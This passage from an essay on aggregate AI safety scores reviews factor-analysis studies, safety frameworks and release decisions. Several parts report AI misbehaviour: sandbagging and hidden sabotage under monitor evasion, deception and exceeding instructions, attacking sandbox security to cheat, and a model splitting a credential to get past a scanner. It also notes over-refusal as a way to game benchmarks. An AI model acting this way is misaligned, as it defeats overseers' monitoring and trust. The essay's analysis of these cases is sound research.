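Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, make the most ambitious case for unity. They tested 24 models from nine companies on 904 scenarios, many with several turns of conversation, covering 37 behaviours from flattery to long-term sabotage. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the results from 1 to 5. Of the correlations between behaviours, 95% were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. In random tables of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. Petrova and Burden compare the result to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

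Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading (−0.113). They take this to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But if 5 is the best mark for every behaviour, as in their rubric, a negative loading would seem to mean the opposite. With 24 models, −0.113 is too close to zero to support either reading.

Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, which makes factor analysis unstable, and they call for replication with more models. The judge's scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the judge and the humans seldom identified the same faults. Using a single judge with one standard of good conduct could make the 37 behaviours look more alike than they are. Petrova and Burden also acknowledge that the factor may exist because developers apply similar training to all these behaviours at once.

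A larger analysis had a different result. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed complete scores for 134 models on eight existing benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and reproduced the correlations between benchmarks poorly. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%, but only the three-factor version met the usual standard of fit. They named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm. Two of the refusal benchmarks correlated at 0.89 with each other and at about −0.7 with a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could therefore raise its score on a simple average of refusal tests by refusing more requests of every kind.

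The three factors also match how the benchmarks score answers. Only the two benchmarks behind "contextual harm" look for fixed strings of words. The four behind "refusal strictness" all use language models as judges, and the two behind "truthfulness" use other automatic scorers. Some of the separation between factors may therefore come from the scorers, just as a shared scorer may explain some of the unity in HELM AIR. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the factor names only summarise which benchmarks go together, and that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data.

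Refusal on its own looks much more unified. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The largest factor was 7.37 times the size of the second, above the ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as having one dimension. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. The sample is smaller than it sounds, because the 61 test-takers were 16 models, most of them run at four randomness settings.

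They also ran a simulation that helps explain why studies disagree. The simulated models differed in only one underlying quantity and answered each prompt with some randomness. With one answer per prompt, the first component captured 24% of the variation. With ten answers it captured 73%, and with thirty more than 85%. A study that collects one answer per prompt can therefore miss a real common factor.

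The choice of models matters just as much. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), OpenAI's Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared the company's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.107. The first component explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15% to 21% expected by chance but less than half of what Petrova and Burden found. Much of the unity in the 24-model study may therefore come from differences between companies. A score could be useful for distinguishing careful developers from careless ones but poor for comparing two models from the same developer.

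### Safety or general ability

Ability could also be the hidden factor. In "Safetywashing" (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with general ability. But safety benchmarks did not all relate to ability in the same way. Results on Machiavelli, one of the six tests now in the Risk Index, correlated negatively with ability.

Petrova and Burden compared their general alignment factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many ability benchmarks. For the 19 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.72, so ability could account for about 52% of the variation in the factor. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a model's use of forbidden tools and its place in a popular chatbot ranking. Capable models may be better at recognising which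 behaviour a test rewards without being more reluctant to break rules under pressure, but this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and measures.

The Epoch index shows that a single scale can be useful for a very mixed set of tests. Ability may not be much more unified than conduct. Petrova and Burden cite a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 66% of the variation in ability, only slightly more than the 60% Petrova and Burden found in their own work. They also cite Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors instead of one among 29 models. If common variation is enough to justify an ability index, it is hard to see why it could never justify a safety index.

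But people use the two kinds of index differently. A user can avoid the tasks a model does badly, whereas an attacker will look for its weakest domain. If one factor explained 60% of the variation in safety, the most dangerous weakness could still be in the unexplained 40%.

### New models and unseen results

Bugaud repeated the seven-topic study with five closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models again helped most with science fraud and surveillance, at 16.4% and 9.4%, and no other topic averaged above 4%. The same topics were hard for new model families, which supports the idea that topics have their own levels of difficulty, and so supports the case for a common factor. The models ran inside GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant whose filters may have blocked some answers.

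The strongly one-dimensional pattern in refusals held up less well when Zhang, Patel and colleagues used a second set of prompts. The ratio of the first factor to the second fell from 7.37 to 3.31, which they call borderline. Good scores on direct requests also did not always carry over to jailbreaks. In tests of basic content safety, *ForesightSafety Bench* found that Meta's Llama models looked robust against direct requests but became several to hundreds of times easier to exploit when testers added jailbreaks, while Anthropic's Claude models stayed safe in both conditions.

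Some tests can no longer show any pattern among the newest models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both averaged 1.00, the maximum, while Mistral Large scored 0.17. A correlation across all 14 models would mostly describe the lower-scoring ones, but release decisions concern those at the top.

Predicting unseen results is a stricter requirement, and the evidence that a single total can meet it is weak. Zhang, Patel and colleagues left one language out of their analysis and predicted which answers in that language would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, their method would rank the safe one higher 87.5% of the time. This is impressive, but the prompts were translations of ones they had already analysed, and the method used each prompt's difficulty as well as each model's safety.

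Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a single test can lose information. They found that they could estimate how a new model would rank on each of their three factors from 25 well-chosen questions, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. But a short test covering all eight benchmarks predicted the order of models on TruthfulQA less well than a short truthfulness test did, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.73. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh and colleagues combined seven beneficial traits, such as honesty about uncertainty, into one score. Its correlation with their other alignment tests averaged 0.25, though it was much higher for some, reaching 0.85 on a test of factual accuracy.

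None of these studies compares total scores with the number of serious incidents in actual use, the figure that matters most to buyers and regulators. Petrova and Burden list such a comparison as future work. It would be difficult because the number of incidents also depends on how many people use a model, and companies report incidents differently. Without it, a high score on a general factor is evidence of how a model will do on other tests, but little evidence of anything else.

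### Changing one domain to see what happens in others

Training experiments provide the best evidence that some parts of safety are connected inside a model. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that they also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect. The result is less surprising if the training changes something that both bad coding and bad advice depend on than if they are separate habits.

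OpenAI researchers then looked for that something. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) identified "persona features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to a toxic or hostile character. Strengthening these patterns made a model misbehave across a wide range of tasks. Dupré la Tour (2025) found other features, linked to explaining and giving advice, that training on bad advice had suppressed. Strengthening those features made the model behave well again. This is much better evidence than a correlation between models, because the researchers changed one thing and saw several behaviours change as a result.

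Jagadeesh and colleagues asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. On programming tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, its score for avoiding this rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on one test was significantly worse. In a separate experiment, they left out all health and science conversations, and the results on health tests still improved.

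The improvement does not seem to come only from models becoming more timid. Refusals on alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9% for a model trained on conversations from many domains. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, the specially trained one still did better on 19 of 20 tests. They also trained a model on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness, and it showed no significant gain, so the conversations alone were not enough. The effect seems to reach ordinary use in a weaker form. The average improvement was 3.6 points on 16 tests that used data from real users, compared with 9.1 across all 53 tests.

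Bad behaviour also spread between domains. When they trained a model to give harmful medical advice, its score on one health test fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score on a set of alignment questions unrelated to health fell by 0.46. A model that had already received the beneficial training lost 0.31 on the health test but only 0.07 on the alignment questions. The two models had also had different amounts of training overall, so the beneficial traits may not explain the whole difference. The experiment still shows that the link between domains can be strong in one model and weak in another. A score that relied on the link would need checking after each major change in training.

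Two other papers qualify the idea of a single switch between good and bad. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that any further training can weaken a model's alignment, so it measures emergent misalignment as the difference between a model trained on insecure code and the same model trained on secure code. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake the general effect of further training for emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tracks eight behaviours separately, including false statements, flattery and help with mass-casualty weapons, because an overall rate could hide which of them had changed.

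*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tests the simple explanation that narrow training removes the good behavior a model learned as an assistant and returns it to how it behaved before. If so, training the same model on different bad datasets should have produced nearly identical answers to every question. Instead, more than half of the misaligned models differed significantly from the original. However, a model's internal activity before the harmful training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in its later alignment scores. So there seems to be a shared tendency, but the training data influence its form.

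All these experiments concern propensity rather than capability. The model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on beneficial traits from many domains also gained 4.7 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 on a software engineering test. Its propensity to cause harm fell, while skills that could make misuse more damaging improved slightly. A common factor underlying conduct would therefore not underlie all of risk, which also depends on capability.

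## Reaching one decision from many results

Someone could accept that no single quantity underlies safety test results and still want a single number. A company with forty test results for a new model has to decide what to do with the model, and a score gives the company and everyone watching it a definite basis for that decision.

### The practical case for one score

If a company releases a model that does well on biology and badly on deception, but holds back another with the opposite results, it has weighed one domain against the other, even if nobody wrote the weights down. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that if someone can rank every possible set of results consistently, and tiny changes in the results never make the ranking jump, some numerical score will reproduce that ranking. So a safety team that claims it can rank any set of results but refuses to give a score seems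 only to be hiding its weights.

This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have a complete ranking, but a company can decide on a release without one. It only has to sort results into acceptable and unacceptable, and it can do that with a separate limit for each domain. If x is a model's failure rate in a domain and L is the limit there, the company calculates

M = max(x₁/L₁, x₂/L₂, …, xₙ/Lₙ)

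and releases the model only if M is 1 or less. Say the limits are 10% for biology, 20% for cyber and 40% for deception. A model that fails 5%, 10% and 60% of the tests has ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so M is 1.5 and the company keeps the model back. Perfect results in biology and cyber would leave M at 1.5.

A defender of scores can fairly reply that M is a single number too. The dispute is then about whether a good result in one domain should offset a bad result in another, and whether limits within a domain are easier to justify than exchange rates between domains. The limits probably are easier to justify, because a biologist can say how much help to a novice would be alarming without deciding how much lying would be equally bad.

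Companies also have more options than releasing a model or withholding it. In September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model from the public, at least temporarily (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month but planned to limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. A company that finds its model poses a biological risk might add filters, while one that fears theft of the model would improve its security. A company cannot tell from a total of 35 which of these measures to take.

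People outside the company want a score for a different reason, to compare any two models. A buyer looking at twenty models in ten domains has 200 results to read, and will probably choose by brand or price instead. Even a score with rough weights might lead to a safer purchase, and it gives developers a reason to compete on safety. For an office that wants a general assistant, slightly wrong weights may do little harm. The score helps least when two models are close and each is safer in some domains, so readers would also need to see how much the ranking changes with the weights.

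A score also makes promises easy to check. If a company promises never to release a model that scores above 40, any journalist can tell when it breaks its word, which is much harder if the company has promised only to use good judgement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not cause a catastrophe, and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

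The company's promise about the score can be checked because the company set the limit in advance and someone can measure the result. Eight promises, one for each domain, would be just as easy to check, and harder to keep by improving the result on only the easiest test.

The remaining argument concerns selective reporting. If a model is no better or worse than its rival and has an even chance of winning each of eight independent tests, it has a 99.6% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.5⁸), so its developer will nearly always have a favorable result to publicize. A formula fixed before testing prevents the developer from choosing which result to headline. Publishing all eight results in the same order for every model does too. Neither stops a developer from choosing convenient tests, and a developer that controls the formula can revise it before the next release.

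### How safety frameworks decide without a total

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' safety frameworks and found that nine set capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger protection. The developer checks each threshold separately and never adds the results together.

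OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In the first domain, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one or can carry out the whole process without human help. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a novice's measured gain does not shrink when other chatbots improve.

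A High result requires different safeguards in each domain. In biology, OpenAI must have protections against misuse in place before release and must protect the model from theft. In cybersecurity, it must also protect against the model acting on its own if OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. For self-improvement, OpenAI needs only better security. After a Critical result in any of the three, OpenAI should halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

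OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. These scores are not conclusive. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence, including how good the tests were, and can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. It then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group therefore uses judgement, rather than a fixed score, to determine whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

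Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and relies on judgement even more. It sets out four thresholds:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- a model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- people rely on a model so much, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
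- models can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit unconditionally to the second list, because it fears that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers still building frontier models would be the careless ones. Earlier versions of its policy had fixed safety levels. Anthropic says it now prefers arguments because it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

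The fourth threshold is an exception because it includes an aggregate measure. Anthropic counts it as met if AI automation plausibly causes overall AI capabilities to advance twice as fast. For example, if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An aggregate seems reasonable here because the question is how fast the whole field is moving, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a model could help with a weapon.

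None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattack, although hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. A framework with separate thresholds can therefore miss a domain, as an average can. Anthropic acted anyway, but an outsider could not have predicted the decision from the current list of thresholds.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now in version 3.1, defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimum ability a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular route if nobody added protections. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in a newsletter on AI risk, a model that reaches one of these levels gets a proportionate assessment and protections while the risk is significant but still below the critical level.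 This reduces the problem with a single threshold, where a small difference in ability decides whether a model gets a great deal of extra attention or none.

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its assessments as "holistic", with an explicit decision at the end about whether the risk is acceptable, but it still assesses each domain separately. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has its own threat description, assessment against each kind of level, and conclusion. Cybersecurity has a separate part.

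The EU code of practice requires this approach from companies that sign it. Under its Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, a developer must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be based on capabilities, though they can also take account of propensities and risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

The domains with thresholds differ from one framework to another:

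| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Yes | Exploratory | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately |

The Google DeepMind column follows METR's list for version 3.0, which predates the tracked levels. The "exploratory" entry for OpenAI comes from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but warns that most of the loss-of-control tiers may change a lot.

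OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation. It thinks that monitoring after release may deal with this risk better than testing before it, which is plausible for something like an election campaign run with thousands of fake accounts. But this means no test result for manipulation could currently stop a release under either its legal document or its *Preparedness Framework*. The two documents also set different thresholds for what counts as severe. The legal document includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that combined all its results into one score would have to settle such differences or hide them.

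### When one domain decides

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time in August 2026. An unreleased model, Astra, did well enough in tests that the company could not rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did not base this decision on any result in biology or self-improvement.

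By September the company had more evidence. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thought Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then watched it break out of a well-protected web browser and take control of the computer underneath. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

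OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

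Crossing one threshold was enough to slow the work down and change what OpenAI had to show before release, but it did not amount to a ban. It is harder to say whether the company followed its own rule, which was to halt development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused some work and continued other work under stricter controls. To judge whether this complied with the rule, an outsider would need to know exactly when OpenAI considered the safeguards specified. A single total score would not have settled what "halt" meant, though its defenders are right that a rule in words leaves more room for interpretation than a number does.

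The release also shows that a company can let good results offset a bad one by judgement, without a formula. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven main points about Astra but gives no total score. Most describe improvements, but one is that Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour. When OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes hide sabotage. The company took this seriously but released Astra anyway, partly because it was less likely than Sol to break safety rules in other tests. Readers can at least see the bad result and disagree with the decision.

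Later the same month, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions to finish a task. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

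In a plain average, slight improvements elsewhere could easily have hidden this problem. Still, the case proves less than it might seem to. OpenAI cited only alignment in explaining its decision, but the reports don't give the model's results in biology or cybersecurity, so we can't tell whether excellent results there failed to outweigh the alignment problem. The reports also don't give the threshold the model had to meet. OpenAI may well have combined the results of several alignment tests into one figure and compared it with a limit. That would still be aggregation, even if each domain got a separate verdict.

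The *Preparedness Framework* also treats alignment as a safeguard rather than as one of its three domains with thresholds. Showing that a model reliably follows instructions and rarely deceives is one way to argue that a dangerous ability won't lead to harm. GPT-6 Astra had already reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and its successor probably had too. A tendency to exceed instructions is much more worrying in a model that can break into well-protected computers. Alignment decided the matter, but how much it mattered probably depended on the model's cybersecurity abilities. Specialists who judged their own domains without talking to each other could miss a danger like this.

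Jackson thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for the decision but objects that a private company should not make it. This is the accountability argument again. If a company sets the bar, runs the tests and announces the verdict without publishing the scores, separate domains give outsiders no more control than a secret total would. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a partial remedy, the safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk that other safety-critical industries also use. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. It admits that this documentation cannot yet be as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants. A safety case can be used to explain how domains interact, which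 a list of thresholds cannot, but readers need more expertise to find its mistakes.

### The cost of testing each domain separately

The more tests can stop a release, the more often one of them will do so by mistake. Suppose a model is acceptable in all eight domains and each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

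or about one in three. A company that released a new model every month and stopped at every alarm would hold back about four acceptable models a year. People would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The usual correction is to use a stricter alarm threshold for each test. If each test has a false alarm rate of 0.625% (5% divided by 8), the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. But stricter thresholds miss more real problems. Testing the average of all eight results once at 5% gives the same overall false alarm rate, and may or may not miss fewer problems.

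To compare these designs, suppose every result includes some random error of typical size 1, where higher means more dangerous. Consider one model that is 2.5 units worse than it should be in a single domain, and another that is 1 unit worse in all eight. The chance that a design raises any alarm is then:

| Design | Acceptable model | Much worse in one domain | Slightly worse in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
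| Eight tests at 5% each | 34% | 86% | 91% |
| Eight tests at 0.625% each | 5% | 52% | 43% |
| One test of the average at 5% | 5% | 22% | 88% |

The average is clearly better at detecting a model that is slightly bad everywhere, because the random errors partly cancel while the small faults add up. This is a good reason to calculate a total, and developers who rely only on separate thresholds may miss such a model. The average is much worse at detecting a model with one serious fault, because the other seven results dilute it. A company worried about both kinds of model could run the separate tests and the test of the average, and divide the false alarm rate it will accept between them.

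The 34% figure also depends on the false alarms being independent. If all eight tests used the same judge model, and its mistakes caused most of the false alarms, the alarms would tend to occur together and the chance of at least one would be lower. If they always occurred together, that chance would be 5%. The lower rate would hardly be an improvement, because the same judge might also miss several real problems at once.

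Investigating worrying results further helps more. Under OpenAI's procedure, such a result in an automated test can lead to a deeper investigation before anyone decides that the model has crossed a threshold. If these investigations correctly cleared four out of five false alarms, the false-alarm rate per test would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm across eight tests would fall to about 8%. The investigations would also have to avoid clearing real dangers.

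How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm leads to. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. OpenAI thereby accepts more false alarms. This makes sense when an alarm leads to a better filter or a few weeks' delay and a missed danger might lead to thousands of deaths. It would make less sense for a test of whether a chatbot is too flattering.

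### Designs between a total and a list

A profile reports the result for each domain without a total, as OpenAI's did for GPT-6 Astra. It suits people who already know what they want to use a model for, and specialists who have to fix the model's faults. For example, a bank that lets a model handle payments can read the results on prompt injection and unauthorised actions and skip those on biology. A profile suits casual buyers badly, because they have to weigh the results themselves.

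A company can also easily slant a profile if it chooses the entries. OpenAI described most of the Astra results as improvements over its own previous model, which doesn't show how Astra compares with other companies' models. A standard list of entries would fix this. Putting a few headline results above the details, as in the EU's three-tier measure of social exclusion, would make profiles easier to read.

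A grade with a floor keeps the total but withholds it from any model that does too badly in one domain. The three invented models compared earlier had average failure rates of 30% for A, 35% for B and 24% for C, and failure rates in their worst domains of 80%, 35% and 60%. If no model may fail more than 50% of the tests in any domain, only B gets a grade. If the limit is 70%, C also gets one and ranks above B. Adding a floor therefore replaces some of the dispute about weights with a dispute about where to set the floor.

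This design suits organisations that buy for many people, such as a health service drawing up a list of approved assistants. They need a ranking, and they need to be able to say that nothing on the list is terrible at anything important. They should leave a margin for error, because a model with a true failure rate of 45% has about a 13% chance of failing more than half of 100 test prompts and being wrongly left off the list. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is below 0.1%.

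A separate index for each domain is probably the most useful for governments that want to know which dangers are growing. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, publishes such indices on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers models from 15 developers and gives each model a Risk Index for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It also scores each model's capability and safety, so a reader can see whether a high risk comes from strong capabilities or poor protections.

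Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index of any model rose over the previous year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. A single average of the four would have shown a rise of roughly a third and hidden that loss of control was rising about three times as fast as chemistry. It would also have hidden which developers were responsible. Risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok models in loss of control and for Tencent's Hunyuan models in biology. It stayed low in all four domains for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models.

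These figures track the highest index so far, which can never fall, so they describe the riskiest models and could rise even while most models improved. They also predate every model released in 2026.

An index for one domain is still an aggregate, and it can have the same faults on a smaller scale. The simplest way to combine capability and safety would be

R = C × (1 − S/100)

where R is the risk, C is a capability score and S is a safety score, both out of 100. A model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 50 gets an R of 20. So does a model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 75. As long as the safeguards hold, it may be fair to treat the two as equally risky. If an attacker removes the safeguards, S drops to zero and the second model is twice as dangerous as the first. This is a particular concern for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers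 can't repair the safeguards afterwards.

In Concordia's separate scores, reasoning models did much better than other models on capability but about the same on safety. In biology, only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful requests in one test, and only 15% did so in another. An official deciding whether to regulate access to dangerous knowledge or to require better safeguards would learn more from those figures than from the index.

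## The argument by analogy and where it fails

Someone who accepts Cartwright's views could use the evidence from safety tests to argue against the aggregate safety score. The argument would go roughly as follows:

1. A safety test establishes how a model behaves only under the conditions of the test.
2. Harm comes about in different ways in different risk domains, so each domain needs its own methods.
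3. People should assume that one quantity lies behind many results only where evidence shows it.
4. For safety, that evidence is lacking.
5. Evaluators should therefore replace the aggregate score with domain-specific methods.

This argument is a reconstruction. Cartwright wrote about physics, economics and social measurement, and neither she nor the AI researchers discussed so far have put the steps together in this way. The score corresponds to F = ma, the tests to a steel ball falling in a vacuum, and everyday use of the model to a banknote blowing about a square. Cartwright thinks physicists go beyond their evidence when they claim that the law governs the banknote. A test-maker who calls a model "the current safest" because of six tests seems to go beyond the evidence in a similar way.

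### Pluralism about intelligence

The closest published position concerns intelligence, not safety. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, place AI researchers on a spectrum from realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity measurable in any system, to pluralists, who think it consists of many capacities, each tied to a particular setting. A desert ant, for example, finds its way home across featureless ground by tracking how far and in which directions it has walked. This would work badly in a forest full of obstacles, where an animal that remembers landmarks would do much better. A pluralist concludes that no single scale ranks the two animals' navigation.

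The realist view has a well-known formula, from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π

Here Υ is the intelligence of an agent π, V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and w is the weight of that environment. An aggregate safety score has the same form, with tests in place of environments. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that anyone who assigns these weights has already assumed that the environments are comparable.

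They list evaluating each domain separately and refusing to combine the results as signs of a pluralist. They also connect pluralism with the belief that AI poses many different threats, which need solutions suited to their context, while realists worry mainly about superintelligence and look for universal principles of alignment. They describe these positions without recommending either, and their version of pluralism is more radical than an opponent of safety scores needs. Their pluralist regards any ranking of different systems by intelligence as a category error, but an evaluator can reject the Risk Index and still say that one model gives novices more help with a virus than another.

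Oldenburg and colleagues also allow for mixed positions. A researcher may believe that intelligence is one capacity but use separate tests because nobody can yet measure that capacity directly. Similarly, an evaluator could believe that safety is a single quantity and still test each domain separately for now. So one can argue for separate methods without claiming that safety lacks unity.

### Test conditions and everyday use

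There is good evidence that models can behave differently outside their tests. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that it had built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. In one case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem, but a scanner stopped it from using an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while its program was running, stating openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time.

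OpenAI paused access to the model. Cartwright's rule against extending a theory beyond its known successes would have been good advice here, because the company had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods. Earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them, but this one often kept trying, so it had many more chances to do something unwanted.

OpenAI's response to the failures is less favourable to the argument. The company turned them into new tests and found that when the model did better on these, it also behaved more safely in use. It also noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and training to correct this kept the model's behaviour good for longer. This is OpenAI's own account, it gives no figures, and staff access was still limited afterwards. But it suggests that test results can carry over to real use if the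 tests reproduce the features that matter. Cartwright could agree, since she accepts that a theory holds in untested cases if its concepts capture everything relevant about them.

The claim that a test establishes something only under its own conditions is therefore too strict. It is more defensible to say that a result carries over as far as the relevant conditions do, but even small changes can be relevant. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on a new test of how often a model attacks the computer systems around it while it works on hacking tasks. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The test conditions thus made the model look much worse than it would be for those users. The failure rate belongs to an arrangement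 of model, instructions, tools and safeguards rather than to the model alone, and this arrangement is a lot like one of Cartwright's nomological machines.

However, the hundredfold difference occurred within a single hacking test, so it is as much a problem for domain-specific methods as for a total. A total does need more results to remain valid in a new setting. If each of six tests has an independent 80% chance of remaining valid, the chance that all six do is 26% (0.8⁶). But one invalid result in six may not change an average much, whereas it could reverse a verdict that depended on that test. Because the limits of test conditions are a reason to distrust both kinds of result in new settings, they don't settle which kind to use.

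### From missing evidence to separate methods

The next step in the argument is that different routes to harm require different methods. This is clearly true of biology and hacking, but less clearly true of hacking and automated research, which share many tasks. Even when the methods differ, their results can sometimes be combined. Doctors measure blood pressure with an inflatable cuff and cholesterol with a blood test, then use both, together with age and smoking, to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack. They can do this because researchers followed large numbers of patients and recorded who had heart attacks.

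The heart example also shows that the demand for a common quantity is too strict. The estimate works if we know how blood pressure and cholesterol each affect the outcome, even if they have no common cause. An expected-harm calculation would be justified in the same way if someone knew how each test result relates to the amount of harm. The demand should therefore be that people combine results only where there is evidence of a common quantity or of how each result relates to a common outcome.

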